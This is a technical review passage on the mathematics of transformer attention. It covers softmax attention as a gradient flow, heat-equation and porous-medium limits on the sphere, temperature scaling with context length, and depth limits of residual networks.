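For the softmax, they prove that no such energy exists. The softmax velocity is −∇log Z(x), where Z(x) is the softmax denominator for a token at x, so an energy would need log Z as its first variation. Adding a little mass at y changes log Z(x) in proportion to the softmax weight that x gives to y. If an energy existed, this change would stay the same when x and y were swapped, just as the mixed second derivatives of a smooth function do not depend on the order of differentiation. But the weight that x gives to y generally differs from the weight that y gives to x.

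Softmax can give two tokens different weights for each other even when their scores are symmetric. Suppose one token sits alone and two others share a second position, and the exponentiated score is 1 between tokens at the same position and 0.5 between tokens at different positions. The lone token's row sums to 2, so it gives each of the others a weight of 0.25. Each paired token's row sums to 2.5, so it gives the lone token a weight of 0.2. Sinkhorn's algorithm makes these two weights equal.

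Geshkovski and colleagues found that a different price restores the gradient flow. They use the interaction energy

E = (1/2β) ∬ exp(β⟨x,y⟩) ρ(x) ρ(y) dx dy

and multiply the price of moving a token at x by Z(x), so that movement costs more where a token has many close neighbours. Steepest ascent of E then divides its ordinary gradient by Z(x), which reproduces softmax attention. For finitely many tokens on the sphere, they verify this when M is symmetric and V = M. For densities, their argument is formal.

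Softmax attention is therefore a gradient flow in the reweighted geometry but not in Wasserstein geometry. The energy is still monotonic. It rises when V is the identity, and its maximum has all the tokens at a single point. It falls when V is minus the identity, and its minimum is the uniform density. However, convergence rates that depend on the convexity of an energy in Wasserstein geometry would need new proofs.

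The reweighted geometry was harder to justify in flat space, because a density may extend to infinity and a smooth energy may have no gradient under such a metric. *A Unified Perspective on the Dynamics of Deep Transformers* left the question open. *SympFormer* gives conditions on the densities under which the softmax gradient flow is rigorous for symmetric score matrices.

The asymmetry also disappears in the heat limit. When Q = K, each token responds only to the density at its own position as the window shrinks, so there are no interactions between distant positions that could be asymmetric. This is why the limiting equation can be a Wasserstein gradient flow even though softmax attention with a finite window is not.

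### Three phases on the sphere

In flat space, Sander and colleagues had to subtract the leading term explicitly. *A multiscale analysis of mean-field transformers in the moderate interaction regime* (Bruno, Pasqualotto and Agazzi, 2025) studies how the dynamics can remove it. The model is softmax attention on the unit sphere with fixed matrices and no feed-forward blocks. The inverse temperature β rises slowly with the number of tokens, a choice based on methods that Llama 4 and Qwen 3 use for long contexts.

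For large β, the velocity splits into a part that depends only on the matrices and a part of order 1/β that depends on the slope of the density. The first part dominates at the start and produces what Bruno and colleagues call the alignment phase. In the limit, each token follows

dx/dt = Pₓ(VKᵀQx) / |KᵀQx|

where Pₓ removes the component along x and so keeps the token on the sphere. The other tokens do not appear in this equation. Attention has become so selective that it returns the value vector for one direction, and with infinitely many tokens there is always one in that direction.

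Alignment has the most complete proof. It requires Q, K and V to be invertible and the initial density to be Lipschitz continuous (its slope is bounded) and positive everywhere on the sphere. Under these conditions, the densities converge to the solution of the limiting equation over any fixed time interval. The main difficulty is that the derivatives of the attention weights grow with β. Bruno and colleagues show that the spread of the weights around their centre shrinks fast enough to keep the velocity uniformly smooth. Because token speeds are also bounded, some subsequence of the densities converges. The limiting equation has only one solution, so the full sequence converges to it.

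In this phase, the tokens follow the linear equation dx/dt = VKᵀQx, up to rescaling to unit length and a change of time variable. The components that belong to the eigenvalue with the largest real part outgrow the others, so the tokens approach the corresponding eigenspace, E. They gather at two opposite points if this eigenvalue is real and simple, but may circulate forever if it belongs to a complex pair.

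The heat phase starts from tokens that already lie in E. It also requires QᵀK to act on E as a positive multiple of the identity and V to act as a positive or negative multiple. Projection onto the sphere then removes the leading term, so the slope of the density at x drives the motion. Its effect is of order 1/β and becomes visible after a time of order β. In rescaled time, the density follows the backward heat equation for positive V and the forward heat equation for negative V.

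The leading term has to vanish almost completely, because a leftover velocity of size δ moves a token about δβ during the heat phase, while the density slope moves it a distance of order one. With β = 100, a leftover velocity of 0.05 would move tokens several times as far as the density slope does.

Bruno and colleagues prove less about this phase than about alignment. They assume that a smooth, positive solution of the heat equation exists on the sphere, insert it into the attention equation, and show that the mismatch goes to zero as β grows. Such a solution exists for any sufficiently smooth positive starting density in the forward case, but only for special ones in the backward case. They do not prove in either case that the density produced by attention stays close to the heat-equation solution.

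The conditions on the matrices are also restrictive. For a heat equation, E must have at least two dimensions, because otherwise it meets the sphere in only two points. The largest eigenvalue of VKᵀQ must therefore repeat, which has probability zero for matrices with independent, continuously distributed random entries. For the theorem to apply to trained matrices, which are not random, the largest eigenvalues would have to be at least approximately equal, differing by less than about 1/β.

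In the forward case, if QᵀK = S and V = −S for a symmetric, positive definite S, then VKᵀQ = −S². The largest eigenvalue of −S² comes from the smallest eigenvalue of S, so the tokens align with the directions in which the scores distinguish them least, and then diffuse there.

Two simulations test the heat phase on purpose-built matrices. In the forward case, 50,000 tokens on a circle at β = 50 start as three overlapping bumps, and their histogram closely follows the heat solution over time. In the backward case, 10,000 tokens at β = 10 form clusters where the heat solution predicts. The backward case is weaker evidence. With scores of unit scale, the attention window has a standard deviation of 0.32, compared with 0.2 for the starting bumps, so the expansion is unreliable, and almost any local attraction would contract each bump towards its centre.

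The last phase begins with several point-like clusters. V is positive and QᵀK is again a positive multiple of the identity. Two clusters at an angle θ interact exponentially weakly and need a time of order exp(β(1 − cos θ)) to approach each other. Bruno and colleagues prove that, in the limit of large β and on the time scale of the closest pair, only that pair moves, along the shortest arc between the two clusters. They assume that the clusters have equal size and that the closest pair is unique. Their proof covers the motion until just before the two clusters merge. An earlier result by Geshkovski, Koubbi and colleagues covers the circle.

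| Angle between clusters | Time scale at β = 10 | Time scale at β = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 4 | 810 |
| 60° | 150 | 7 × 10¹⁰ |

At β = 50 these times are far longer than the heat phase, which lasts for a time of order β. At β = 10, clusters 30° apart can merge in less time than the nominal heat phase takes. The phases therefore separate cleanly only when β is large, and a model with moderate β may show all three at once.

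No proof yet connects the phases into a single sequence. Alignment brings tokens close to E only after a long time, and the proof takes β to infinity first. Bruno and colleagues have not shown that E remains stable at finite β, or that the tokens arrive there with a density smooth enough for the next phase. Their error bound for approximating finitely many tokens by a density also grows exponentially with time, so it is weak for phases that last for a time of order β or longer.

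### Attention without the denominator

The denominator Z(x) is responsible for the logarithm in ∇log ρ. In a narrow window, Z(x) is proportional to the density at x, so dividing by it turns ∇ρ into ∇ρ/ρ. If a constant replaces Z(x), repelling tokens move with velocity −∇ρ, and the continuity equation gives

∂ρ/∂t = ∇·(ρ∇ρ) = ½Δ(ρ²)

This is a porous-medium equation, named after its use for gas seeping through soil or rock. The general diffusion equation is ∂ρ/∂t = ∇·(D∇ρ), where D sets the rate of spreading. The heat equation has D = 1 everywhere, but here D = ρ, so a region with four times the density diffuses four times as fast, and tokens in a nearly empty region hardly move.

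This dependence changes the shape of a spreading cloud. Under the heat equation on a line, a concentrated cloud immediately develops thin tails that extend arbitrarily far, and its width grows as the square root of time. Under the porous-medium equation, the cloud keeps a sharp edge. If it starts from a point and has total mass one, its density at time t is (R² − x²)/(6t) inside the edge and zero outside, with R = (9t/2)^(1/3), so its width grows as the cube root of time.

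*Nonlinear diffusion limit of non-local interactions on a sphere* (Peletier and Shalova, 2025) proves convergence to this equation for a model with two simplified attention heads. One head is fixed and attracts tokens over long distances. The other repels them over a distance that shrinks to zero, while its kernel (the function that gives the strength of interaction between two positions) keeps an integral of one. In the limit, the repulsion becomes the term ½Δ(ρ²) and the attraction remains as a drift.

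The proof relies on the system without the denominator being a Wasserstein gradient flow. As the repelling kernel narrows, the repulsion energy approaches ½∫ρ², whose first variation is ρ. Peletier and Shalova write the kernel as a smaller smoothing operation, its "convolution square root", applied twice. The repulsion energy is then half the squared L² norm of the density smoothed once. Since the total energy falls, this smoothed density stays bounded, and a comparison with the heat flow also bounds its gradient. These bounds limit oscillations, so a subsequence converges. The smoothed and original densities have the same limit, which solves the porous-medium equation with drift. Different subsequences could have different limits, because the solution may not be unique.

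The theorem requires a square-integrable starting density, a smooth and rotationally symmetric attraction, and a repelling kernel whose convolution square root is nonnegative. The heat kernel satisfies this last condition. For the exponential kernel in attention, Peletier and Shalova verify the other conditions on the repulsion but not this one, so their theorem does not by itself cover attention. They expect similar methods to help prove that softmax attention converges to the heat flow.

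They also suggest that language models could use such a pair of heads, with attraction selecting a meaning and local repulsion keeping synonyms such as "couch" and "sofa" apart. This is an interpretation, which they do not test on a trained model. Real attention also keeps the denominator, which makes tokens in sparse regions respond as strongly as those in dense regions to the same relative change in density.

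### Running the heat equation backwards

When tokens attract one another, the formal limit is the backward heat equation, which is ill-posed. It has no solution for most starting densities, and where a solution exists, a tiny change in the starting density can make an arbitrarily large difference soon afterwards. A ripple cos(kx) in the density grows like exp(k²t), whereas under the forward heat equation it would decay like exp(−k²t). For k = 40, the ripple grows by a factor of nearly nine million in time 0.01.

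A solution therefore exists only if the fine ripples are extremely weak at the start. Their size must fall off roughly like exp(−ck²) for some positive c, as it does in a density that has already undergone forward diffusion. Bruno and colleagues give the example of a mixture of blurred points, or bumps. The backward equation shrinks a bump produced by forward diffusion for a time s back to a point in the same time s. The smooth solution ends when the first bump collapses. They conjecture that the collapsed point then stays in place while the other bumps continue to shrink.

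A finite list of tokens never satisfies this condition, because its density consists of spikes, which contain ripples of every wavelength. Even 10,000 tokens drawn at random from a uniform density have ripples of about 1% at each wavelength. Attention still has a well-defined solution starting from any such list, so a finite β must prevent the explosive growth.

The exact mean-shift identity shows how. Attention moves tokens up the gradient of a density that the window has already smoothed, and smoothing multiplies the ripple cos(kx) by exp(−εk²/2). Near a uniform density, the growth rate is therefore

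k² exp(−εk²/2)

instead of k². The table compares the two rates at β = 100, which corresponds to ε = 0.01.

| k | Backward heat equation | Attention at β = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 22 |
| 10 | 100 | 61 |
| 14 | 196 | 74 |
| 20 | 400 | 54 |
| 40 | 1600 | 0.5 |

The two agree for ripples much wider than the window. Attention amplifies ripples with k close to √(2β) fastest and barely affects those much finer than the window. The maximum growth rate is about 0.74β. At β = 100, one layer corresponds to time 0.01, so no ripple grows by more than a factor of about two per layer. Bruno and colleagues accordingly describe attention at finite β as a form of regularised denoising. The limit on growth disappears as β goes to infinity, which is why convergence is so difficult to prove in the attracting case.

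When tokens repel, the same numbers are rates of decay. Attention smooths broad ripples at nearly the rate the forward heat equation predicts, but it smooths a ripple with k = 40 about 3,000 times more slowly than predicted. The forward equation is therefore a safe approximation only for features of the density that are wider than the window.

The table below lists the limiting equations, with time rescaled where necessary and B = K⁻¹Q. For the sphere, the value matrices in the heat and porous-medium rows are for the case where QᵀK is the identity.

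| Normalisation | Value matrix | Limiting equation | What the proof or calculation covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rows and columns, flat space | −QᵀK | ∂ρ/∂t = Δρ (½Δρ with the corrected constant) | Velocity |
| Rows, distance scores, Q = K | −QᵀK | ∂ρ/∂t = Δρ | Velocity |
| Rows, distance scores, Q ≠ K | −QᵀK | ∂ρ/∂t = ∇·(ρ(x)∇[log ρ(Bx)]) | Velocity |
| Rows, sphere, time of order 1 | Any invertible V | Each token follows VKᵀQ independently | Evolution of the density |
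| Rows, sphere, time of order β | −I | ∂ρ/∂t = Δρ | Heat solution fits attention with vanishing error |
| Rows, sphere, time of order β | I | ∂ρ/∂t = −Δρ | The same, while a smooth solution exists |
| Constant denominator, sphere | −I | ∂ρ/∂t = ½Δ(ρ²) | Evolution of the density, if the kernel condition holds |
| Constant denominator, sphere | I | ∂ρ/∂t = −½Δ(ρ²) | Formal calculation |

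## When the approximation holds: temperature, context length and dimension

The expansion of the attention average requires a window narrow enough that the density changes little across it, but with enough tokens that a sum over them behaves like an integral. Raising the inverse temperature β narrows the window and so leaves fewer tokens in it. In *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers*, Bruno and colleagues calculate the range of β that meets both requirements. They fix a query q on the unit sphere, draw n keys (the tokens it attends to) independently from a smooth density ρ, and let β grow with n.

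### Counting the keys in the window

Relative to a perfect match, a key x has the softmax weight exp(−βT), where T = 1 − ⟨q,x⟩ is half its squared distance from q. Only keys with T up to about 1/β matter much, so the window has a radius of about 1/√β. Let k be the intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which the keys vary near q. If the keys spread over the whole sphere in d dimensions, k is d−1. The volume of the window is proportional to β^(−k/2), so it holds about

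m = nβ^(−k/2)

keys, up to a constant. This number falls to one when β reaches n^(2/k). With 100,000 keys and k = 2, the window holds about 1,000 keys at β = 100, ten at β = 10,000 and usually none at β = 1,000,000.

Bruno and colleagues prove that attention has three regimes, depending on how β compares with n^(2/k). If β is much larger than n^(2/k), the nearest key gets almost all the weight, so the output is essentially that key, at a distance of order n^(−1/k) from q. If β is a fixed multiple of n^(2/k), a few neighbours share most of the weight, and their shares vary between samples of keys from the same density, however long the context is. If β is much smaller than n^(2/k) but still large, the output is an average over many keys around q, none of which has a noticeable share of the weight.

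When attention averages in this way, the key of rank r has exp(−(r/m)^(2/k)) times the largest weight, once m includes the right constant. The nearest 0.7m keys account for half the total weight when k = 2, but it takes the nearest 2,200m when k = 10, because most of the volume of a ten-dimensional neighbourhood lies far from its centre. In high dimension, counting the keys within 1/√β of the query therefore badly underestimates how many contribute.

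### Drift against sampling noise

Averaging over many nearby keys is not enough to produce a heat equation. The drift towards denser regions shifts the average by about 1/β. The keys in the window lie about 1/√β from q in all directions, so an average of m of them has a random error of about 1/√(βm). The drift exceeds this error only if m > β. Substituting m = nβ^(−k/2) gives

β < n^(2/(k+2))

or n^(2/(d+1)) for keys that fill the sphere. Bruno and colleagues prove that well below this limit the shift converges to the drift, and that well above it only Gaussian noise remains. At the limit itself, the two are of similar size. So a Post-LN layer with V equal to the identity is an Euler step of the backward heat equation, with a step size of about 1/β, only if β is large and still well below n^(2/(k+2)).

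Between n^(2/(k+2)) and n^(2/k), attention still spreads its weight over many keys, but the direction in which it moves a token depends mostly on which keys happen to be in the sample. Widely spread attention weights therefore don't show that a head follows a heat equation.

The first three columns of results below are for 100,000 keys.

| Intrinsic dimension k | Drift limit n^(2/(k+2)) | Nearest-key scale n^(2/k) | Drift limit with constants | Keys needed at β = 5k |
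|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 316 | 100,000 | 450 | 50 |
| 10 | 6.8 | 10 | 38 | 500,000 |
| 50 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 50 | 10²³ |

The powers of n omit constants, which are large in high dimension, so the values 6.8 and 1.6 are scalings, not actual temperatures. The fourth column includes the constants from Bruno and colleagues' theorem, assuming keys spread almost evenly over the sphere and a log-density with a slope of about one in each direction.

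The approximation still fails with these higher limits on β, because β also has a lower limit. The expansion holds only if the inward shift of the average on the sphere, k/(2β), is small. For k = 50 and β = 50 the shift is 0.5, which would put the average halfway to the centre of the sphere. When β is large enough to make the window sufficiently narrow, the noise is already larger than the drift.

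The last column gives the number of keys at which drift and noise are equal when β = 5k, which keeps the inward shift at 0.1. This number is 50 for k = 2 and half a million for k = 10, and no text is long enough for k = 50. A steeper density hardly helps in high dimension. Multiplying the slope by ten raises the drift limit tenfold for k = 2, but only by a factor of 1.2 for k = 50.

### Attention heads in practice

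In Vaswani and colleagues' base model, each head compares 64-dimensional queries and keys. If their entries have a typical size of one, both vectors have length 8. Dividing their inner product by √64 leaves scores between −8 and 8, so the effective β is about 8. At that value the inward shift is k/16, which is small only if the keys vary in very few directions. For larger k, the main obstacle in a long context is the width of the window, and sampling noise matters less.

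Training can increase the norms of the queries and keys, which raises β. Since the effective β varies from token to token, one head may average over many keys for some tokens and select a single key for others.

The intrinsic dimension could be far below 64. Bruno and colleagues note that if the keys lie on a smooth surface through the query, k is the dimension of that surface. If the query lies off the surface, the same counting works once the smallest possible distance is subtracted. But in that case attention averages around the nearest point of the surface, so the output differs from q by an amount that does not shrink as β grows. The heat equation requires the query to lie among the keys, and low dimension alone does not ensure this. Bruno and colleagues do not measure k in trained models, so it remains unknown from their work which heads, if any, meet the theorem's conditions.

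### Why log n and a power of n can both be right

At a fixed β, attention weights flatten as more tokens compete, so some long-context models multiply the scores by a factor that grows with n. Qwen, SSMax and SWAN-GPT use a factor proportional to log n, and YaRN uses (log n)². Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Attention Scaling in Long-Context Transformers*, justify the logarithm with a model in which every pair of tokens has the same cosine c. With identity matrices, a token gives itself the unnormalised weight exp(β) and gives each of the others exp(βc). Its own weight balances the combined weight of the others when exp(β) = n exp(βc), or

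β = log n / (1−c)

The critical value is 23 for n = 100,000 and c = 0.5. Well below it, each token averages almost uniformly over all the others, and well above it, each token attends only to itself. In the limit of many tokens, one layer without a residual connection raises the cosine from 0.5 to 1 below the critical value and to 0.8 at the critical value, but leaves it unchanged above. With a residual term of unit length, the cosine rises to 0.8 below the critical value and 0.64 at the critical value, and again stays at 0.5 above.

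Chen and colleagues also let the cosines vary. If the cosines lie between 0.2 and 0.8 and n is again 100,000, the widest angle between tokens shrinks when β is below 14, and attention leaves the tokens where they are when β is above 58. Under a further assumption about how the cosines are distributed, each token attends to a small group of similar tokens in an intermediate range of β. The critical β remains proportional to log n.

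In this model the angles are equal, so the gap between the best score and the rest stays at 1−c as n grows. Because the weights are exponential in the score, a β proportional to log n is enough for the best key to outweigh n competitors. In the random-key model, the number of dimensions is fixed, so the keys crowd together as n grows. The gaps between the best scores shrink like n^(−2/k), so β must grow like n^(2/k) to keep the best key's weight dominant.

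The number of points that fit on a sphere with every pair at least a fixed angle apart grows at most exponentially with the dimension k. With fixed gaps, k must therefore grow at least in proportion to log n. If k grows exactly in proportion, n^(2/k) stays constant, but the factor omitted from the polynomial scale grows like k, and hence like log n, so the two laws agree. At 100,000 tokens log n is 11.5, so real heads could plausibly fall on either side of the boundary where k is proportional to log n.

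*A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (Hayase and Karakida, 2026) gives a rule that covers both cases. For one row of attention scores, let N(t) be the number of tokens whose score is within t of the highest, including the top token itself. Each of these tokens has at least exp(−βt) times the largest weight, so together they can matter as long as N(t) is comparable to exp(βt). The critical β is the largest value of log N(t)/t over all score gaps t. Hayase and Karakida prove that if β is much smaller than this value, the difference between the two largest weights vanishes, and if β is much larger, one token gets all the weight.

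With equal angles, N(t) jumps from 1 to n at t = 1−c, so the scale is log n/(1−c). With random keys, a few close neighbours at gaps of order n^(−2/k) determine the maximum, and the scale is n^(2/k). For independent Gaussian scores, the scale is √log n, which Chen and colleagues derive in an appendix.

Hayase and Karakida also applied the rule to the scores of trained models. In Qwen-7B-Chat, which has a training window of 8,192 tokens, the critical β grew roughly like (log n)^2.3 in tests with a context of 16,384 tokens and like (log n)^1.75 with 32,768. When they separately varied the exponent of the model's length-dependent multiplier, next-token predictions were best at 2.5 and 2, close to the values from the scores. For a GPT model with 124 million parameters, a context of 1,024 tokens and a learned β for each position, the scores gave exponents between 0.52 and 0.69, and the learned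 values gave 0.35 to 0.46. Neither model's results support log n as a universal rule.

These exponents do not rule out a polynomial law, because log n changes little over the lengths tested. Between 64 and 1,024 tokens, √log n grows by a factor of 1.29, and so does n^(2/k) when k is near 22. A fit over that range cannot distinguish the two, and it does not measure k.

The agreement suggests that models work best when β grows at the same rate as the critical scale. If the keys behave like random points in a fixed dimension k, a β proportional to n^(2/k) eventually exceeds n^(2/(k+2)), beyond which noise exceeds the drift. Attention that stays equally selective as the context grows would then leave the regime where the heat equation applies.

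### Simulations of the predicted regimes

Bruno and colleagues tested their theory on a sphere in three dimensions, where k = 2. They drew 10,000 keys from a smooth density and computed how attention would move a query at each point, for five values of β. For this setup, the drift limit is of order 100 and the nearest-key scale is of order 10,000.

| β | Appearance of the vector field |
|---|---|
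| 100,000 | Rough, set by the nearest key |
| 10,000 | Rough, set by a few close keys |
| 1,000 | Smoother, but still noisy |
| 100 | Large-scale drift begins to show |
| 10 | Same structure as the density gradient |

The progression matches the theorem, although Bruno and colleagues judge it from plots and do not report an error for each field. Their test also uses a dimension that favours the heat equation. Their second experiment, with k = 4, tested the weights but not the drift. The average largest weight rose from near zero to near one around β = 2√n, which agrees with the predicted power of n.

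A vector field that is good for one layer may still give poor results over many. Smart, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Attention as In-Context Empirical Bayes*, tested repeated attention as a way of removing noise. Adding Gaussian noise of variance σ² to a set of points changes their density in the same way as running the forward heat equation for a time σ²/2. Running the equation backward for the same time should therefore recover the original density. Each of their layers moves a token a fraction η of the way to its local average and advances time by η/β. Because the update is already a step toward the local average, there is no leading term to remove.

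The experiment started with 5,000 tokens drawn from a standard normal distribution, with added noise of variance 0.25. The backward heat equation predicts that the variance falls linearly from 1.25 to 1 over a time of 0.125. Across 20 random seeds, only intermediate values of β reproduced this decline. The variance fell too slowly when β was small, because each token averaged over too much of the distribution, and the tokens formed clusters too early when β was large.

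The slow decline has a simple formula. For a Gaussian cloud with variance v, attention gives

dv/dt = −2v/(v + 1/β)

whereas the heat equation gives −2. At β = 1 and v = 1.25, the rate is only −1.1. The variance is still 1.11 when it should have reached 1, and it needs a time of 0.24 to get there. For large β the formula approaches the heat equation, so the early clustering must come from the finite number of tokens.

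The maximum growth rate for ripples, about 0.74β, roughly indicates when this happens. At this rate, the 1% ripples left by random sampling would reach full size within a time of 0.125 once β exceeds about 50. The useful range of β for this experiment would then run from several to a few tens.

Smart and colleagues also prove that attention followed by a final averaging step recovers the best possible estimate of the clean tokens for a class of distributions that includes all Gaussians. Their proof takes the number of tokens to infinity first and then β to infinity, so it does not establish which β to use for a given number of tokens, even though this choice determines whether the method works in the simulation.

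### Weights that vary across layers and heads

The heat-equation results use one attention head with the same matrices in every layer. Two papers relax both assumptions for the more general transformer PDE. *A Unified Perspective on the Dynamics of Deep Transformers* proves that the equation has a unique solution and is the mean-field limit for several heads whose matrices change continuously with depth, provided the initial tokens lie in a bounded region. *Multi-Headed Transformer Architectures as Time-dependent Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (Massucco, Del Grande and colleagues, 2026) describes the heads by a probability distribution over their weights, which may also change with depth.

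These extensions lose much of the information about where the tokens end up. With fixed weights, attention steadily raises or lowers a single energy. If the weights change between layers, so does the energy, and it can rise even while the tokens move in a direction that would otherwise lower it. Massucco and colleagues show that the tokens approach stationary points of a limiting energy if the total change in the weights over infinite depth is finite. In their simulations on a sphere, tokens settled when the weights did, but neither settled nor formed lasting clusters when the weights kept oscillating.

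A transformer with a finite number of layers always has a finite total change, so the condition cannot be checked directly. The practical question is whether the weights change slowly enough for tokens to respond before the energy changes again.

The heat equation can also fail when there are several heads. Even if every head were local, their drifts would add, and an attracting head could cancel a repelling one. A theorem about multi-head attention as a particle system therefore does not imply that the particles diffuse.

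### Query, key and value matrices

Massucco and colleagues' description of attention as a gradient flow requires QᵀK = V in every head. The matrices can vary between heads and layers, but Q and K always determine V.

Part of Bruno and colleagues' analysis does not need this link. The counting argument depends only on the scores, and their theorem about the output allows any fixed V. But unless V is a multiple of the identity, the leading term Vq dominates the density drift and the layer no longer takes a heat step, although the theorem still correctly describes one attention output.

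### Feed-forward blocks

None of these analyses includes the feed-forward block. Adding it to the continuity equation is easy, because it gives each token a further velocity g(x) that does not depend on the other tokens. With attracting attention in the heat regime, the combined equation is

∂ρ/∂t = −Δρ − ∇·(ρg)

where time runs at a rate of 1/β per layer. In these units, a feed-forward update of size s contributes a velocity of size βs. At β = 100, an update of 0.05 gives a velocity of 5, compared with a density drift of order one. The Laplacian is still present, but the feed-forward block largely determines where the tokens go.

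The heat equation can describe a whole layer only if the feed-forward update is no larger than about 1/β. Otherwise, it can describe only what attention adds to a flow that something else controls. Smart and colleagues leave open how feed-forward blocks affect a finite set of tokens.

### Causal masks and position

*A Unified Perspective on the Dynamics of Deep Transformers* includes the causal mask by giving each token an extra coordinate for its position. The density then describes position and content together, and a token attends only to the part of the density at earlier positions. The theorem requires a positive share of the tokens to be at position zero, so that every token has something to attend to. Ordinary text doesn't meet this condition in the long-sequence limit, because it has only one first token, whose share of the sequence shrinks to zero as the text gets longer.

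The mask also changes the number of keys in the scaling argument, since a token at position i has only i keys. For k = 2, the drift limit is about 10 at position 100 and 316 at position 100,000. In a layer with β = 50, sampling noise would dominate the motion of the early token while the later one would follow the density gradient, so a single heat equation cannot describe both.

Rotary position embeddings rotate queries and keys by angles that depend on position, so the query in effect points in a different direction for each key position. Bruno and colleagues show that the nearest-key scale keeps the same power of n, with the density averaged over these directions. Their result concerns only the attention weights. The values are not rotated, so the leading term of the output becomes an average of many different directions and generally differs from q. Attention therefore need not move q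 a small step along the density gradient.

### Dependent tokens and growing errors

Words in a text are not independent samples. Bruno and colleagues extend the nearest-key result to tokens that depend only on others within a fixed number of positions, as long as close matches to the query do not tend to occur together. A text that repeats a phrase could easily violate that condition. In such cases, Bruno and colleagues expect the power of n often to stay the same, but the random weights would have a different distribution.

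Even if the input tokens were independent, the first attention layer would make each token depend on the others. Mean-field theorems handle this dependence by comparing the finite set of tokens with a density that evolves according to the transformer PDE. The distance between the two at the input is the initial error, and the theorems bound how much it can grow.

Such bounds typically rely on Grönwall's inequality. If a small difference between two token distributions changes their velocities by at most L times that difference, the gap between them grows by at most a factor of exp(Lt) in time t. The starting gap may already be large, because the usual Wasserstein distance between n random points in k > 4 dimensions and the density they are drawn from shrinks only like n^(−1/k). Ignoring constants, 100,000 tokens in 10 dimensions start at a distance of 0.32. With L = 1, the bound reaches 2.3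 at time 2, which is more than the diameter of the unit sphere, so the bound is uninformative.

The bound in *A Unified Perspective on the Dynamics of Deep Transformers* likewise has a factor that depends on time and on the size of the region containing the initial tokens. Massucco and colleagues' error bound depends on the squared size of QᵀK, summed over layers and averaged over heads. They propose scaling the weights down with depth to keep this total bounded, which reduces each layer's effect.

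These are worst-case bounds, and real errors may grow more slowly or even shrink, as sampling ripples do when tokens repel one another. When tokens attract, the fastest-growing ripples can roughly double in each layer, so a 1% ripple could reach full size in six or seven layers. The mean-field description is therefore least reliable over many layers when tokens attract and it predicts clusters.

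## When a stack of layers converges to a differential equation

Mean-field theorems compare a finite set of tokens with a density, and both evolve in continuous time. A transformer, however, updates its tokens in a few dozen discrete steps. A single stack of layers can always be interpreted as an Euler scheme, because some ODE fits any finite list of steps. The depth limit is the stronger claim that networks approach the same ODE as their number of layers grows.

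### Small steps and smoothly changing weights

Let a network have L layers, with weights θₖ in layer k. The standard theorem has two conditions. Each layer makes a change of order 1/L,

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + (1/L) f(xₖ, θₖ)

and the weights are samples θₖ = θ(k/L) of one smooth function that does not depend on L. Neighbouring layers then differ by about 1/L, and doubling the depth inserts new layers between the old ones. Under these conditions, Marion, Fermanian and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling ResNets in the Large-depth Regime*, prove that the distance between a residual network and its ODE is at most a constant divided by L.

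The earlier example dx/dt = −x, which starts at 1 and reaches 0.368 at time 1, gives an idea of the sizes involved.

| Layers | Euler result | Error | Guaranteed bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.316 | 0.051 | 0.215 |
| 24 | 0.360 | 0.008 | 0.036 |
| 96 | 0.366 | 0.002 | 0.009 |

The last column uses the error bound from *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?*, which is

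C(e^Λ − 1) / (2ΛL)

Here Λ is the Lipschitz constant of f, the largest factor by which f can magnify a difference between two inputs, and C is the maximum rate at which the velocity changes along a path. Both equal 1 in this example. The bound is four to five times the true error because it allows for errors that grow, but in this equation they shrink.

If the weights jump by a fixed amount between layers, the velocity must change by a fixed amount within a time of 1/L. C then grows in proportion to L and cancels the L in the denominator. In one of the paper's counterexamples, the weights alternate between 1 and −1, and each layer adds θ²/L to the token, so the network moves the token by 1 at any depth. An ODE that interpolates the weights passes through θ = 0 between every two layers and moves the token by 1/3. The gap therefore stays at 2/3 however many layers there are.

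A different ODE, with constant velocity 1, would fit this network perfectly. The example rules out an ODE built by interpolating the weights, but the layers' combined effect can still be smooth when the weights are not.

A stricter test is whether paths cross. If two solutions of a smooth ODE met, they would have to coincide at all times, so distinct solutions never meet. The same paper shows a trained 300-layer network whose paths do cross, so no such ODE describes it. In the ODE for a transformer without a causal mask, the same rule applies to the tokens of one sequence, so distinct tokens can come arbitrarily close but cannot merge in finite time.

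### Independent random weights

Training usually starts from independent random weights, which do not vary smoothly from layer to layer. The effect of this depends on how the displacements from different layers add up. The table shows the total displacement after 100 layers.

| Push per layer | All in one direction | Random directions (typical) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/L = 0.01 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1/√L = 0.1 | 10 | 1 |

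In a network with random weights, the updates from the L layers partly cancel, so their sum grows only as √L. If each update is multiplied by 1/L, the network therefore returns its input almost unchanged when L is large. Marion, Fermanian and colleagues prove that 1/√L is the only power of L that avoids both this outcome and exploding outputs. Their proof covers residual layers whose output matrix has independent random entries with mean zero, and it gives the same critical scale for backpropagated gradients.

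The scaling factor makes a large difference at ordinary depths. For 24 layers without scaling, the average squared change is bounded between about 17,000 and 17 million times the squared length of the input. With a factor of 1/√24, the multiple is between 0.64 and 1.66, and with 1/24 it is between 0.02 and 0.04.

At the scale 1/√L, the limit is a stochastic differential equation,

dX = G(X) dB

where B is Brownian motion, a continuous random path whose increments are independent and have a variance equal to the elapsed time. A layer that lasts for a time of 1/L thus gets a random push with variance 1/L and typical size 1/√L. The token has no well-defined velocity in the limit, because a move of 1/√L in a time of 1/L has speed √L. Convergence is also slower. For Gaussian weights, the error bound falls as 1/√L, so halving it takes four times as many layers.

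This noise comes from the weights, unlike the noise behind a heat equation. All the tokens in a sequence share those weights, so two tokens at the same point get the same push. The diffusion describes how one token's path varies between networks with different random weights, not how tokens spread out within one network. *Clustering in Deep Stochastic Transformers* (2026) studies this limit for transformers, where attention also couples the tokens' paths.

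Marion, Fermanian and colleagues also tried weights of intermediate smoothness, generated by a form of random motion with a parameter H that runs from ½ for independent increments towards 1 for smooth ones. In untrained networks with 1,000 layers, the boundary between explosion and no change lay near a factor of 1/L^H. They then trained networks on handwritten digits and small photographs. Networks with a factor far above the boundary could not learn, but those well below it mostly performed about as well as those on it, even though they did almost nothing to their input before training. The theorems do not cover attention, which the researchers leave to future work.

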